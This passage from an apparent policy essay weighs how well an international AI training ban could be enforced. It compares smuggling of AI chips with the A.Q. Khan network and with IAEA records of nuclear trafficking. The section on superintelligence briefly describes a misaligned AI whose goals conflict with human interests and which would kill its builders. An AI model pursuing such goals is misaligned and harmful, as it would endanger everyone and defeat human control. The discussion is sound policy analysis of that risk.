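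The methods resembled those of chip smugglers. Workshops in several countries each made a few types of centrifuge part and sent them with false papers to Dubai, where someone repackaged them for Libya. Workers at a Malaysian factory reportedly thought they were making parts for the gas industry, though American officials doubted this. Uranium gas was flown to Libya directly from Pakistan, according to Breivik and Toft. It is still unclear how much of this the Pakistani government approved. The government says Khan acted alone, but his laboratory reportedly handed out brochures for nuclear equipment at an arms fair in 2000, and its staff told visitors that the government had approved everything on offer.

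Detecting the network was not enough to stop it. Dutch intelligence began to watch Khan in the early 1970s, but American officials, who wanted to learn more, persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him. The network then traded for more than two decades. It collapsed only after October 2003, when the authorities seized a shipload of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television in 2004, was pardoned within a day and was put under house arrest. By 2007, prosecutors in eight countries had charged about fifteen other people, and the longest sentence was a little over seven years.

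Fear of stings could reduce demand from governments. Iraqi officials suspected that Khan's offer was a trap, because Pakistan was an American ally, and asked for a sample before going further. If police and intelligence agencies often posed as chip dealers under a training ban, governments might likewise hesitate to buy from real dealers.

### How rare are real buyers of nuclear material?

Khan mainly sold the means to make bomb fuel. People who try to sell the fuel itself seem to have much more trouble finding a buyer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, recorded 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was out of proper control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that only 359 of them, nearly 8 percent, were probably connected with trafficking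 or malicious use. For 2024, the IAEA put three of 147 incidents in that category.

Most of the traffickers were opportunists with little planning or skill. Seizures of material that could be used in a weapon usually involved grams, and none since 1994 has involved kilograms. Some sellers had no radioactive material and were trying to cheat their customers. But the IAEA has received reports of a few better organized attempts in the past decade.

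Many of the known buyers of smuggled nuclear material were undercover police officers. In Moldova, investigators broke up four smuggling attempts in five years with the help of an officer who posed as a gangster, according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Black Market With Suspected Russian Links Seeks Islamic State Extremists* (2015). In Georgia in 2006, police caught a man with highly enriched uranium in his pocket. Bronner's *100 Grams (and Counting...)* says the investigators came to the final meeting without cash and almost lost him.

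There are signs of real buyers, however. The Moscow Times' *Officials Say Crime Ring Has Uranium* (2011) reported that investigators were looking for a North African man believed to have tried to buy weapons-grade uranium from a suspected crime syndicate. The Moscow Times' *Georgia Details Nuke Investigations* reported that arrests in the Georgian city of Batumi also suggested genuine interest, and quoted the Harvard nuclear expert Matthew Bunn as saying that "real buyers are rare". The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that Western intelligence agencies feared that thieves had stolen enough Russian uranium for a bomb and had spent sixteen years looking for a buyer.

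If thieves really had a bomb's worth of uranium and couldn't sell it in sixteen years, there must be very little demand outside governments, or buyers and sellers must find it very hard to trust each other. Either would be encouraging for a training ban. But the evidence is biased. Stings use fake buyers, so they can reveal little about how many real buyers exist, and the police are least likely to discover the sales that succeed. Countries report incidents to the IAEA voluntarily, as Nuclear Engineering International points out, and the agency does not know how many sales have succeeded.

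The IAEA's records also cover stray radioactive material but not centrifuges. Anyone judging the 1990s nuclear black market by them would have seen petty criminals with a few grams of uranium and missed Khan's business with Iran and Libya.

In some ways, AI chips would be easier to buy than uranium. There are about 20 million of them, they don't set off radiation detectors, and many people already know how to smuggle them. But a few dozen kilograms of highly enriched uranium could make a bomb, whereas a government would need thousands of working chips, and engineers to run them, to train a powerful model. An operation of that size would give foreign spies more to find.

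### Would a government want superintelligence?

A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would kill its builders along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have no reason to buy chips for a secret superintelligence project.

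Scher and colleagues concede that anyone who built an aligned superintelligence might gain "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power". They write that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. Most leaders would presumably find that unacceptable if they believed it. A dictator who expected to lose a war and be executed might take the risk, especially if his scientists were afraid to tell him that their system was dangerous. Other leaders might think the experts were wrong.

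The argument that superintelligence would destroy its builder also hardly applies to weaker models. An army might want a secret model that was only somewhat better than its rivals' at finding software flaws or planning operations. Such a model could be useful without threatening its owner, but training it might still break the ban. If it worked, the army might then train a larger one. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, since nobody knows in advance which model will be too dangerous. A government could therefore train a model that was too dangerous without ever having decided to build superintelligence.

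MIRI's argument would therefore probably reduce demand from governments without eliminating it. Scher and colleagues seem to expect this too. They want force to remain available partly because some governments might wrongly think that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

### Why one successful buyer could matter most

While the harm from drugs depends largely on how much people consume, the danger from illegal training depends much more on who has the chips and how many they have in one cluster. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 16,000 H100s could do as much training in a year as the largest training runs of 2025. That is 2.4 percent of Epoch AI's middle estimate for all chip smuggling into China through 2025. If a thousand companies had 300 H100s each, there would be far more smuggled chips in total, but each company could do at most about a fiftieth as much training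 in a year.

The number of determined buyers also matters. Suppose five governments start secret projects, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5). Driving a thousand chatbot companies out of the black market would change this figure only if it made chips harder for the governments to find. Halving each project's chance of success to 5 percent would reduce the figure to 23 percent.

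The Khan network's business with Iran shows how much a small purchase can matter. Iran reportedly paid $3 million for two containers of used centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably could not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network. Iran's enrichment program later led to years of sanctions, sabotage and airstrikes, which cost far more than the network earned. The shipment was only one cause of this, since Iran also received other help and did much of the work itself.

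A successful secret project could also bring down the agreement. If the United States discovered that another country had trained a model better than any lawful one, it might attack or decide that it had to catch up. Scher and colleagues recognize that leaders could have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned the treaty, a few thousand smuggled chips could lead governments to resume training on millions of registered ones.
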